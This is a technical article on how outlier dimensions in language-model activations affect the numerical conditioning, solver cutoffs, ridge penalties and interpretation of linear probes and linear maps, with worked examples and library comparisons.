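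The errors made while forming G have the same harmless structure. Each entry $G_{ij}$ is a sum of products $x_{ti}x_{tj}$ over the tokens t, and its rounding error is at most a small multiple of $\sqrt{G_{ii}G_{jj}}$. Demmel's theorem allows for errors of this kind in G. The multiple grows with the number of tokens. With 100,000 tokens, it is at worst 100,000 times the relative rounding error of a single operation, and typically a few hundred times, because errors of opposite sign cancel.

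Demmel gives the example of a four-by-four system whose rows and columns differ in scale by up to 25 powers of ten. Its condition number is about 10⁵⁰, far beyond what float64 would be expected to handle, yet every component of the computed solution was correct to almost 14 decimal digits. He concludes that rescaling the matrix before a Cholesky solve gains nothing, since the ordinary algorithm already satisfies the better bound.

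The two condition numbers differ because they allow for different errors. Subtracting 0.1 from the variances of a and b, which are both 1, makes the covariance matrix of a, b and c singular. κ(G) measures this change relative to the largest entry, a million, which makes it one part in 10 million. But the change is 10% of the entries it affects, and rounding to float32 never changes a 1 by 10%.

The theorem measures errors in units of contribution to the prediction, because $D_j w_j$ is a coefficient multiplied by the typical size of its column. A single error bound covers all the contributions together, so if c contributes 1,000 times as much to the predictions as a does, the relative error allowed in a's coefficient is 1,000 times that allowed in c's, or about 0.1% in this example.

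Neither an outlier nor a coordinate that hardly varies harms Cholesky, because D accounts for the scale of both. Some of Li's 18 nearly singular matrices may therefore be easier to solve than we would expect from their condition numbers.

### When the protection fails

Demmel's bound helps only if rescaling the columns makes the matrix well conditioned, and rescaling doesn't do this when the outlier direction is spread over many columns. For example, rotating a, b and c can give each new coordinate a variance of about 333,334. Float32 numbers of that size are 1/32 apart, so storing the covariance matrix in float32 can change each entry by up to 0.016. Together these changes can move the smallest eigenvalue, 0.1, by almost half its value. The same can happen in models with a QuaRot-style rotation and in models trained so that no coordinate stands out.

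Several outliers that spike at the same tokens are a milder case. Suppose two coordinates both reach 2,557 at the first token of every 4,096-token text and otherwise vary independently with variance 0.25. The spikes give each a variance of about 1,596 and make their correlation 0.9998. The correlation matrix of these two coordinates alone has a condition number of about 13,000. Solving in float32 still works but loses about four digits of precision. The regression can estimate the sum of the two coefficients well, but it can estimate their difference only from the small independent variation at ordinary tokens.

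Constant offsets have a similar effect when nobody subtracts the means. Two independent coordinates with mean 50 and variance 1 have the second-moment matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2501 & 2500 \\ 2500 & 2501 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 5,001 and 1. Dividing both columns by the same number leaves the ratio at 5,001.

Finally, κ(A) can be large without any outlier if ordinary coordinates are nearly copies of one another. Cholesky may then stop with an error because rounding has made the quantity under a square root negative. Demmel also shows that the factorisation is certain to succeed if the smallest eigenvalue of A is above roughly (d² + d)ε, and that some pattern of rounding errors will make it fail if that eigenvalue is at or below ε.

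For a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, the first threshold is 1.0 in float32 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ in float64. The guarantee never applies in float32, because the eigenvalues of A average exactly 1 and the smallest therefore can't be above 1. In practice rounding errors partly cancel, so float32 usually does much better than the guarantee, but failures are common enough that quantisation software adds damping before factorising.

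### Singular values that the software throws away

An SVD-based solver divides by every singular value of X. If a column is an exact copy of another, one singular value should be zero, but rounding makes it a tiny nonzero number, and dividing by it produces enormous, meaningless coefficients. Solvers therefore treat singular values below some fraction of the largest as zero. The usual fraction is

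$$\max(n, d) \times \text{machine precision},$$

where machine precision is the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the format can hold, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for float32. With 100,000 rows in float32 the cutoff is 1.2% of the largest singular value.

In the three-coordinate example, the singular value for c is 1,000 in units of $\sqrt n$. The singular value is 1.38 (0.14% of the largest) for the direction where a and b move together and 0.32 (0.03%) for the direction where they move oppositely. Both are below the cutoff, so the solver discards them and fits the target using c alone. If the target is a + b, the prediction is the same for practically every token, and the solver gives no error message.

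The number of rows affects this in an odd way:

| Rows (float32) | Cutoff, relative to the largest | Directions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.012% | all three |
| 10,000 | 0.12% | c, and a and b moving together |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | c only |

Collecting more data makes the fit worse, because the cutoff rises with n while the ratios between the singular values stay the same.

Measured spectra also lose most of their directions to the cutoff. At a cutoff of 1.2%, a direction needs at least 1/7,000 of PC1's variance to be kept. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 has 99.87% of the variance and the other 3,583 directions share the remaining 0.13%, so at most nine of them can reach that level. In Llama-3.1-8B, with the first tokens included, at most about 250 of the other 4,095 can.

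Whether this happens depends on the library, and sometimes on whether the fit runs on a CPU or a GPU. PyTorch's documentation gives the formula above as the default cutoff for the pseudo-inverse, using the precision of the input's format. PyTorch's least-squares function has the same default on a CPU. On a GPU, the function's only method is a QR factorisation that assumes X has no redundant columns and applies no cutoff. A float32 fit of the example with 100,000 rows would therefore return good coefficients on a GPU and useless ones on a CPU. The NumPy-style interface in PyTorch's *linalg.py* also uses an SVD-based solver on the CPU and plain QR on the GPU.

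In version 2.0, NumPy made the same formula the default for its least-squares function. The source code converts the data to float64 first and uses float64's precision in the formula, so the cutoff for 100,000 rows is only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. NumPy's pseudo-inverse function has a fixed default cutoff of 10⁻¹⁵. Its rank function uses the precision of the input's format, so it would return a rank of 1 for the float32 example, although the least-squares function keeps all three directions.

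Many researchers fit probes with the Python library scikit-learn. In version 1.8, its ordinary linear regression uses the formula with the precision of X (scikit-learn, *_base.py*), so float32 activations get the 1.2% cutoff. Version 1.9, released in June 2026, replaced the formula with a tolerance that the user can set (scikit-learn, *Version 1.9*, 2026). With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the parameter's default in version 1.8, the regression would keep all three directions in the example.

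| Function | Default cutoff, float32, 100,000 rows |
|---|---|
| PyTorch, pseudo-inverse | 1.2% |
| PyTorch, least squares on a CPU | 1.2% |
| PyTorch, least squares on a GPU | none |
| NumPy, least squares | 0.000000002% |
| scikit-learn 1.8, linear regression | 1.2% |

The 1.2% cutoff is much more cautious than it needs to be. A standard SVD routine in float32 makes errors of very roughly 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the largest singular value, and the smallest singular value in the example is 5,000 times larger than that. NumPy's documentation mentions an alternative from the textbook *Numerical Recipes*, which replaces max(n, d) with the square root of n + d + 1 and halves the result. For 100,000 rows this gives a cutoff of 0.002%, which is low enough to keep the example's smallest singular value.

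Neither cutoff accounts for the scale of the columns. An outlier in a single coordinate does little harm to a Cholesky solve, but it sets the threshold for the SVD, which most people consider safer. Demmel (1992) also proved a better bound for singular values, based on the condition number of X after scaling each column to unit length, but a solver that compares every singular value with the largest one does not benefit from it. Converting X to float64 before solving avoids the problem at any realistic number of rows, and so does standardising the columns.

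The pseudo-inverse of $X^\top X$ needs the same care. With 4,096 coordinates in float32, the cutoff formula discards eigenvalues below 1/2,048 of the largest, regardless of the number of tokens.

### The step size in gradient descent

Gradient descent starts from some initial coefficients and repeatedly moves them a small step downhill. Take the loss $\frac{1}{2n}\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2$ and let C be the second-moment matrix, which equals the covariance when the means are zero. If $w^*$ is the least-squares solution, the gradient is $C(w - w^*)$, and a step of size η changes the error $e = w - w^*$ to

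$$e_{t+1} = (I - \eta C)\,e_t .$$

Along the eigenvector $v_i$, each step therefore multiplies the error by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, and for that to hold in every direction the step must satisfy

$$\eta < \frac{2}{\lambda_1}.$$

The largest eigenvalue thus limits how fast gradient descent reduces the error in every direction. With the common step size $\eta = 1/\lambda_1$, the error along $v_1$ vanishes in one step. The error along $v_i$ is multiplied by $1 - \lambda_i/\lambda_1$ at each step, so it takes about $\lambda_1/\lambda_i$ steps to fall by a factor of $e$ (2.72). For the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, this ratio is the condition number.

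In the example, the largest stable step size for gradient descent is 0.000002. At half that size, the error takes about 526,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e along the direction in which a and b move together, and 10 million along the direction in which they move oppositely. If c had variance 1, as it does after standardising, the largest stable step size would be much larger, and at half of it the slowest direction would need only about 19 steps.

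Most probes are classifiers with a logistic loss. With two classes and coefficients that start at zero, the curvature of that loss is initially exactly a quarter of C. The allowed step is therefore four times as large as for linear regression, but the ratio between the fastest and slowest directions is the same.

Massive activations cause another problem when each step uses a random batch of tokens. A coordinate that equals 1,000 at one token in 1,024 and is close to zero elsewhere has a variance of 976 over the whole dataset, which would allow steps of up to 0.002. In a batch of 256 tokens with one spike, the mean square is 3,906 and the limit is 0.0005. With a step of 0.001, every such batch multiplies the error in this coordinate's coefficient by 2.9 and reverses its sign. Batches without a spike leave the error almost unchanged, because the column is nearly zero there. About 22% of batches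 contain a spike, so the coefficient grows without limit even though the step is only half of what the full data would allow.

### Momentum, L-BFGS and Adam

Momentum adds to each step a fraction β of the previous one:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t) + \beta\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

Steps along a thin direction keep pointing the same way and build up, while steps along the steep direction alternate and partly cancel. With the best choice of η and β, the number of steps depends on the square root of the condition number:

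| Method | Steps per factor of e, κ = 10 million | κ = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, $\eta = 1/\lambda_1$ | 10 million | 19 |
| Gradient descent, best fixed step | 5 million | 9.5 |
| Momentum, best settings | 1,600 | 2.1 |

The best step size and momentum β depend on the largest and smallest eigenvalues, which are rarely known in advance. In the raw example, the best β is about 0.9987. With the usual β of 0.9 and a step size of $1/\lambda_1$, the slowest direction still takes about a million steps to converge.

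L-BFGS, a standard method for fitting logistic regressions, estimates the curvature from recent changes in the gradient and rescales its steps accordingly. It works well when a few eigenvalues are very large. In exact arithmetic, the closely related conjugate gradient method would solve the three-coordinate example in three steps, one per eigenvalue.

In a real model, a few outlier directions likewise add only a few steps. After those, the speed of convergence depends on the remaining directions, whose eigenvalues in GPT-2 small still span a wide range. L-BFGS also stores only a limited number of past steps, and it works best with gradients from the whole dataset instead of small batches.

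The number format also matters. Until version 1.8, scikit-learn's L-BFGS solver for logistic regression converted float32 data to float64. According to scikit-learn, version 1.9 computes the gradient in float32 to save time and memory. Anyone who relied on the conversion for numerical reasons now has to convert the data explicitly.

Adam removes much of the imbalance caused by outlier dimensions, because it has a separate divisor for each coefficient and each outlier has its own coefficient. All coefficients then move by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the scale of their columns.

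Moving every coefficient by the same amount is a problem because a coefficient of 1 on column a has the same effect on the predictions as a coefficient of 0.001 on column c. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step on c's coefficient changes a typical prediction by 1. Keeping these changes to about 0.01 requires a learning rate of 0.00001, and a's coefficient then needs about 100,000 steps to get from 0 to 1. The number of steps now grows with the ratio of the standard deviations, 1,000, instead of the ratio of the variances, a million. Starting with a high learning rate and lowering it over time reduces the number of steps further.

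Adam doesn't correct for correlations because it scales each coefficient's step separately. After the rotation that spreads c over three columns, the three gradients have similar sizes, so Adam divides them by similar amounts and loses most of its advantage over gradient descent with momentum.

### Probes that stop early

Almost nobody trains a probe for 10 million steps, so a probe trained by gradient descent can end up far from the exact solution. Suppose the target is a + b + c/1,000, where c accounts for 21% of the variance and a and b account for the rest. Gradient descent with $\eta = 1/\lambda_1$ fits c's part exactly in the first step, then improves slowly. After 10,000 steps the probe explains 24% of the variance, while the exact solution explains all of it. Reaching 90% takes about 545,000 steps.

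Slow convergence is hard to detect from the loss curve. After the first step, the loss falls by about 0.0004% per step, so a rule that stops training when the loss improves by less than 0.01% would stop immediately. Stopping rules based on the size of the gradient have a related weakness, because the gradient along $v_i$ is $\lambda_i$ times the remaining error. An error of 1 in the coefficient for the thinnest direction produces a gradient of 0.1, while an error of a millionth in c's coefficient produces a gradient of 1.

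The probe's 24% does not mean that the layer contains little information about the target. This misreading is especially likely when comparing layers. In Pythia-160M, PC1 dominates after layer 3 but not in the embeddings, so the same number of training steps fits much less of the bulk at the later layer.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of six models that process images and text, to detect, for instance, whether a pedestrian is present in a simulated traffic scene. They standardised the activations because the variances of individual coordinates differed substantially across layers, and they worried that this would affect the conditioning of the training problem and make comparisons between layers less reliable. They note that most earlier work trained probes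 on raw activations.

Theodoridis and colleagues did not report how the same probes perform without standardising, so the size of the effect in their models is unknown. They also used a variant of Adam, and they tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5 and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. Both precautions would reduce the effect.

Stopping early can also make a probe look better than it should. If an outlier dimension tracks the label, as Rudman and colleagues found in GPT-2 after fine-tuning, the probe reaches high accuracy almost immediately, and its coefficients give little information about the rest of the hidden state.

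Stopping early can prevent overfitting when the low-variance directions contain mostly noise. After t steps from zero, gradient descent has fitted a fraction $1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t$ of the solution along $v_i$, roughly what ridge regression with a penalty of $1/(\eta t)$ would fit. In the example, that penalty is 100 after 10,000 steps, much larger than the eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1 for the directions of a and b.

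## How ridge penalties and probes favour the outlier directions

Researchers usually fit probes with a penalty on large coefficients to keep them from memorising their training data. The standard ridge penalty favours directions along which the hidden states vary a lot, because a small coefficient along them is enough to change the prediction. An outlier dimension therefore keeps nearly all of its coefficient, while the penalty can shrink the coefficients of ordinary directions to almost nothing. Classifiers trained without a penalty often favour the outlier directions too.

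### How much each direction shrinks

Ridge regression adds the squared size of the coefficients to the least-squares error:

$$\min_w \; \tfrac{1}{n}\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2 + \delta\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

where δ is the ridge penalty and the columns of X have mean zero. Setting the gradient to zero gives $(C+\delta I)\,w = z$, with C the covariance matrix and $z = X^\top y/n$. The ordinary least-squares solution $w^*$ satisfies $Cw^* = z$, so along eigenvector $v_i$

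$$v_i^\top w \;=\; \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\delta}\; v_i^\top w^* .$$

Ridge regression keeps half of the least-squares coefficient along a direction whose variance equals the penalty. It keeps 99% if the variance is 100 times the penalty, and 1% if the variance is a hundredth of the penalty.

Whitened coordinates, which rescale every eigen-direction to variance 1, show why. Let $u_i = v_i^\top x/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ be a token's position along direction i in these units, and let $b_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i}\,v_i^\top w$. The prediction is then $\sum_i b_i u_i$, so the size of $b_i$ is the standard deviation of what direction i contributes to the prediction. The penalty becomes

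$$\delta \sum_i \frac{b_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

In the three-coordinate example, a contribution with standard deviation 1 adds δ/1,000,000 to the ridge penalty if it comes from the outlier c, and 10δ if it comes from the direction in which a and b move oppositely. The second penalty is 10 million times the first, and this ratio is the condition number of the covariance matrix.

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, standardise their hidden states because the penalty otherwise hardly restrains the high-variance coordinates, whether or not they are useful. The formula shows that these coordinates add least to the penalty, since they need only small coefficients. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also standardises, but for the mistaken reason that high-variance coordinates would otherwise dominate the penalty.

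### A penalty of 1% of the average variance

The right δ depends on the scale of the data, so a convenient rule is GPTQ's default of 1% of the average diagonal entry of C. This rule works badly when one direction holds most of the variance.

Let T be the total variance and w₁ the share of PC1. The penalty is 0.01T/d, and the average eigenvalue of the bulk is (1 − w₁)T/(d − 1). For large d their ratio is

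$$\frac{\delta}{\bar\lambda_{\text{bulk}}} \;\approx\; \frac{0.01}{1-w_1}.$$

If PC1 held almost no variance, the penalty would be 1% of the average bulk eigenvalue. When PC1 holds 97% of the variance (w₁ = 0.97), the penalty is a third of the average bulk eigenvalue, and a bulk direction of average variance keeps 75% of its coefficient. At w₁ = 0.999, the penalty is ten times the average bulk eigenvalue, and the same direction keeps only 9%.

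Applying the formula to the PC1 shares that Delisle and Tan measured at the middle layer of several models gives the following:

| Model | Coefficient kept by an average bulk direction, all tokens | Same, first token of each text dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 96% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 99% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12% | 24% |

Most directions keep less than this, because a few strong ones raise the bulk's average variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 4,031 weakest directions keep about 70%, calculated from their average variance, while the 64 just below PC1 keep more than 98%.

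The rule does no harm when the variance is less concentrated. In the models studied in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, the five largest coordinates together held at most 31% of the variance. If the top directions hold a similar share, a 1% penalty is only about 1.4% of the average remaining eigenvalue.

In the three-coordinate example, which is an extreme case, the average variance is about 333,334, so a ridge penalty of 1% of that is about 3,333. With this penalty, the outlier keeps 99.7% of its coefficient, the direction in which a and b move together (eigenvalue 1.9) keeps 0.06%, and the direction in which they move oppositely keeps 0.003%. If the target is a + b + c/1,000, the ridge solution explains 21% of its variance, nearly all of it through c.

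After standardising, the eigenvalues are 1.9, 1 and 0.1, the average variance is 1, and the penalty is 0.01. The three directions keep 99.5%, 99% and 91%. Standardising works only if the outlier has its own coordinate. If a rotation has spread c evenly over all three coordinates, their variances are already nearly equal, so standardising leaves the 0.06% unchanged.

### Classifiers, with and without a penalty

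*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) applies the same change of coordinates to the logistic loss, which most probes minimise. The loss depends only on the predictions, so it does not change, and the penalty again becomes the sum of $b_i^2/\lambda_i$. The shrinkage factor is no longer exact, because the curvature of the logistic loss changes during training. The curvature is largest when the probe is undecided and falls towards zero as the probe becomes confident, so a given penalty shrinks the coefficients more once the probe separates the classes well.

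Removing the penalty does not remove the preference if the classes are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training example right. Doubling the coefficients of such a classifier always lowers the logistic loss, so the coefficients grow without limit and only their direction settles down. With gradient descent, the direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which solves

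$$\min_w \; \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_t\,w^\top x_t \ge 1 \;\text{ for every example } t,$$

where $y_t$ is 1 or −1. Penalised logistic regression approaches the same direction as its penalty goes to zero. Holstege and colleagues point out that $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is once more the sum of $b_i^2/\lambda_i$, so among all the classifiers that separate the data, this one prefers high-variance directions.

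Suppose coordinate a is 1 and coordinate c is 1,000 in every training example of one class, and −1 and −1,000 in every example of the other. Either coordinate alone classifies the examples perfectly. The maximum-margin classifier has coefficients proportional to 1 and 1,000, so c supplies 99.9999% of the score. If c is no longer correlated with the label in new data, accuracy falls to chance, even though a still separates the classes perfectly. Dividing c by 1,000 before training makes each coordinate supply half of the score.

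Separable data are common in probing because a hidden state often has more coordinates than there are labelled examples, which makes nearly any labelling separable. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that all 148 concepts it tested were perfectly separable. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 layers on six datasets and could separate the training data in 152 of the 168 cases.

### When the preference helps

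A single penalty is ideal for every direction only under a particular assumption about the target. Suppose the true coefficient along direction i is $\beta_i$ and the noise has variance σ². Shrinking a coefficient reduces its random error but introduces a bias, and the two balance when the direction keeps the fraction

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \sigma^2/(n\beta_i^2)} .$$

The ideal penalty for that direction is therefore $\sigma^2/(n\beta_i^2)$, which is the same for all directions only if all the true coefficients have the same magnitude. For raw hidden states, equal coefficients would mean that a coordinate 1,000 times as large as its neighbours also has 1,000 times as much effect on the target.

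Outlier dimensions are sometimes very useful for prediction. Rudman and colleagues could classify film reviews from one high-variance coordinate of a fine-tuned GPT-2 almost as well as with the full model. Favouring that coordinate would improve a probe trained on few labelled examples. Massive activations at the first token, however, are nearly the same for every text, so favouring them doesn't help.

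A shared ridge penalty does damage mostly when it is too large for the ordinary directions. With 10,000 tokens and σ = 1, the ideal penalty is 0.0001 for an ordinary direction with a coefficient of 1, and 100 for the outlier c if its coefficient is 0.001. Using 0.0001 for both hardly affects c, which keeps 99.99% of its coefficient at a penalty of 100 and essentially all of it at 0.0001. Using 100 for both leaves an ordinary direction of variance 1 with only 1% of its coefficient. With thousands of examples, leaving a few outlier coefficients unpenalised adds little error.

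Even this damage can be mild for a classifier. Where the penalty is much larger than the eigenvalue, the ridge solution is approximately $z/\delta$. For two equally common classes labelled 1 and −1, z is half the difference between the class means. An overpenalised probe therefore weights ordinary directions by the difference between the class means and ignores the correlations between coordinates. The scores shrink overall, but this doesn't affect how they rank the examples. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), changing the penalty of a hallucination probe by a factor of 10,000 changed its AUC, which measures how well it ranks positive examples above negative ones, by at most 0.8%. This result covers only one kind of probe, and a regression that needs predictions of the right size would suffer more.

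Rathmayr and colleagues give the clearest evidence that favouring high-variance directions can help once the coordinates are standardised. They trained a probe to detect whether a model's response contains claims that its source documents do not support. The probe averages a separate model's hidden states over the response tokens, which excludes the first token of the input. It then standardises the averages, keeps the 512 directions with the most variance, and fits a logistic regression. With 15,090 training responses and up to 5,120 coordinates, a probe on all the directions overfitted, with an AUC 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training data than on the test data. Keeping 512 directions cut the gap to about 0.01 and gave a test AUC of 0.88 to 0.89. Tuning the penalty on all the directions did slightly better, but the difference was too small to matter. Discarding low-variance directions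 and penalising them more heavily thus serve the same purpose.

This preference for high-variance directions does the most harm when one of them correlates with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Holstege and colleagues give such shortcuts as a reason for whitening, but note that a high-variance direction can also carry the signal.

### RAPTOR

Gao and colleagues designed RAPTOR for researchers who fit a probe and then use its coefficients to steer the model. Steering means adding a multiple of some direction to the hidden state while the model runs, to make its output more positive or more sarcastic, for example. The probe reads the hidden state of the last token, and the procedure for each layer is as follows:

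1. Subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation, using the training examples only.
2. Fit a logistic regression with each of 100 ridge penalties, from 10,000/n down to 0.01/n, where n is the number of training examples, and keep the penalty with the highest accuracy on separate validation examples.
3. Fit again on the training and validation examples together.
4. Divide each coefficient by its coordinate's standard deviation, which converts the probe back to the units of the hidden state, and rescale the result to length 1.

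They standardised the coordinates so that a few with high variance would not determine the choice of penalty. They tested the method on six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and on six datasets with two classes each, such as true and false statements about cities.

| Method | Accuracy, average over layers | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 81.9% | 86.6% |
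| xRFM, a nonlinear method | 81.9% | 86.4% |
| GCS, which averages many probes | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| Same probe, penalty fixed at 1/n | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| Difference of class means, raw activations | 74.7% | 82.7% |

Tuning the penalty gained 3 to 3.5 points over 1/n, scikit-learn's default strength. The tuned and fixed-penalty probes both used standardised activations, and the comparison includes no ridge probe on raw ones, so the results don't show how much standardising contributed. Its contribution may have been small here, because massive activations are uncommon at the last token.

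RAPTOR's tie with xRFM depends somewhat on the data split. On CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, RAPTOR was 1.9 points ahead at the best layer. The lead disappeared when Gao and colleagues put all statements about the same subject on the same side of the split.

They also measured how much the probe's direction changes after dropping a random 20% of the examples. The cosine similarity between the resulting directions, averaged over layers, had a median of 0.90 for RAPTOR and 0.81 for the fixed penalty. The difference of class means was more stable than either, though less accurate. This fits the ridge formula, since a larger penalty moves the probe towards the difference of means. xRFM came out less stable, but that comparison is harder to interpret because its directions were in standardised units and the others in raw units, and cosine similarity differs between the two.

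### Comparing layers and models

A fixed penalty can distort a comparison between two sets of activations with different variances. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) used linear probes to predict the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes from the activations of a trained image model and of a copy with random weights. With a ridge penalty of 1, the probe explained 88% of the variance in the positions for the trained model and 33% for the random one. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised these figures to 91% and 66%, which removed more than half of the apparent benefit of training. Activations in the random models had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so the fixed penalty shrank their coefficients much more.

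The same thing can happen between layers of one language model. The residual stream tends to grow with depth, so a constant penalty shrinks the coefficients of early layers most. A penalty of 1% of the average variance instead shrinks bulk coefficients most in layers where PC1 dominates. With this penalty, an average bulk direction in Pythia-160M keeps 99% of its coefficient in the embeddings and 88% after layer 3. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B it keeps only 23%, but it keeps 99% if one removes the few tokens with very large norms. A dip in probe accuracy at a layer where PC1 dominates could therefore come entirely from the penalty.

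Theodoridis and colleagues standardised each layer separately, which makes the average variance 1 at every layer, so a given penalty is always the same fraction of that variance. Correlations between coordinates still differ from layer to layer, which is a reason to tune the penalty for each layer as well.

Dividing each token's hidden state by its length doesn't serve the same purpose because, like RMSNorm, it leaves an outlier as large relative to the other dimensions as before. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), probes on hidden states rescaled this way were almost exactly as accurate as probes on raw ones. This shows that the probes did not need the length of the hidden state, but it does not test the penalty's preference for outliers.

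### Reading the coefficients as a direction

Researchers often treat a probe's coefficients as the direction in which the model represents a concept, but this can be badly misleading when the activations have outlier dimensions. For example, if the target is a + b + c/1,000 and c varies 1,000 times as much as a, the small raw coefficient of c makes it look irrelevant, although c contributes as much variation to the prediction as a does.

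The coefficients also differ from the direction in which the hidden states actually move when the target changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the coefficient vector a filter and the direction of movement a pattern, a distinction that Haufe and colleagues introduced for brain-imaging data in 2014. One obtains the pattern by multiplying the coefficients by the covariance matrix:

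$$a = C\,w .$$

In the example, the pattern is (1.9, 1.9, 1,000), which points almost exactly along c. Its cosine with the coefficient vector is 0.003, so the two are nearly perpendicular. In standardised units the cosine is 0.97, so the large angle comes almost entirely from the scale of c.

The gap between coefficients and pattern is also wide in real probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) covers 150 probes that were trained on standardised activations from two models and converted back to raw units. The median cosine between coefficients and pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference between the class means. It was also more stable than the coefficients. In the least similar pair of five fits on overlapping data, the median cosine was 0.99 for the pattern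 and 0.82 to 0.84 for the coefficients. Correlated noise also contributes to the gap, because a probe can give a coordinate a large coefficient just to cancel noise that it shares with an informative one.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the vector representing a feature and the vector that reads it out can be almost perpendicular. The two must be closely aligned if both have lengths near 1, but an outlier dimension makes the representing vector very long, so this guarantee does not apply.

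With a ridge penalty δ on raw activations, a probe's coefficient along each eigenvector is $z_i/(\lambda_i+\delta)$. This is approximately the filter's value, $z_i/\lambda_i$, where the variance $\lambda_i$ is far above δ, and approximately $z_i/\delta$, which is proportional to the pattern, where the variance is far below δ. A probe on data with outliers can therefore be a filter along the outlier directions and a pattern along the rest, and δ determines where it changes from one to the other.

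Probes without an intercept can also favour outlier dimensions. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) takes its concept directions from logistic probes fitted without an intercept to residual-stream activations and rescaled to length 1. Such a probe has no constant term to set its threshold, but an outlier dimension that is near −58 at every token can act as one. A coefficient of −0.017 on that dimension adds about 1 to every score and almost nothing to the penalty. The resulting direction then includes a component unrelated to the concept.

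In steering, the effect of an intervention on each coordinate depends on that coordinate's unit. Suppose a standardised probe has the coefficient 1 on two coordinates with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1,000. In raw units the coefficients are 2 and 0.001. Adding this vector to a hidden state moves the first coordinate by four standard deviations and the second, the outlier, by a millionth of a standard deviation. The pattern moves each coordinate in proportion to how much it normally varies with the target, which is why *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* favours it for specifying a concept.

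## When activations are what the linear map must predict

When a linear map predicts hidden states, ordinary least squares fits each target dimension with its own coefficients, so an outlier dimension does not affect the fit of the others. It causes problems when the dimensions share a limit on rank or sparsity, or are judged by a single accuracy score. A reconstruction of the activations can then explain more than 99.9% of the total variance while missing a third of the variance outside the outlier direction.

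### One regression per target column

*Jump to Conclusions* (2023) uses linear regression to predict a later layer's hidden states from an earlier layer's. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fits linear maps between the residual streams of two models from the same family. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) fits the affine map that best predicts an MLP's output from its input, to find out how much of the MLP's computation is linear.

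If $w_j$ and $y_j$ are the j-th columns of W and Y, the squared error is

$$\lVert XW-Y\rVert_F^2 = \sum_j \lVert Xw_j - y_j\rVert^2 .$$

No coefficient appears in more than one term, so each target column has its own separate regression. In the three-coordinate example, the coefficients for predicting a and b are the same whether or not c is also a target, even if c is unpredictable. Outliers among the inputs can affect every column's regression, because all the regressions use the same X.

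Minimising squared error fits each output coordinate separately. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) instead fits a map from a small model's hidden states to a large model's by minimising the average length of the error vector, without the square, which couples the coordinates. The gradient with respect to the prediction is the error vector divided by its length. If a token's outlier prediction is off by 50, that token counts about a fiftieth as much towards fitting the ordinary coordinates as a token whose total error is 1.

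### What ties the columns together

If W is limited to rank k, the columns can no longer be fitted independently, because the predictions can vary along only k directions. The best rank-k map keeps the k directions along which the unrestricted predictions vary most. A rank-1 map fitted to copy a, b and c copies c and predicts the mean for a and b, yet it explains 99.9998% of the total variance.

To count the directions that an MLP's linear part uses, Whipp finds the smallest rank that reaches 90% of the full map's R² (the share of variance explained). In the example that rank is 1, although two of the three coordinates are unexplained, so Whipp also reports the median R² over the output coordinates. The two numbers distinguish an MLP whose linear part mostly predicts a few outlier dimensions from one that is linear throughout.

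With a fixed ridge penalty δ, each column is still fitted independently of the others. But if a researcher chooses δ by the validation error summed over all columns, the outlier column c effectively determines δ for the rest. Explaining another 0.01% of c's variance lowers that sum by 100, as much as explaining all the variance of 100 ordinary columns.

With plain gradient descent, the scale of a target does not affect how many steps its column needs, because the rate at which the error shrinks depends only on X. Adam needs more steps for larger targets because it moves each coefficient by roughly the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.001, a coefficient takes about 1,000 steps to reach 1 and about a million to reach 1,000, a size that an outlier target may require.

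In Whipp's experiments on GPT-2's second MLP, exact least squares explained 95% of the output variance on held-out tokens. A linear layer trained for 3,000 steps explained about 25%, and it needed about 50,000 steps to converge. The input covariance had a condition number of about 30 million, and one output coordinate had about 100 times the median variance. The comparison does not separate the effects of the ill-conditioned inputs and the high-variance output.

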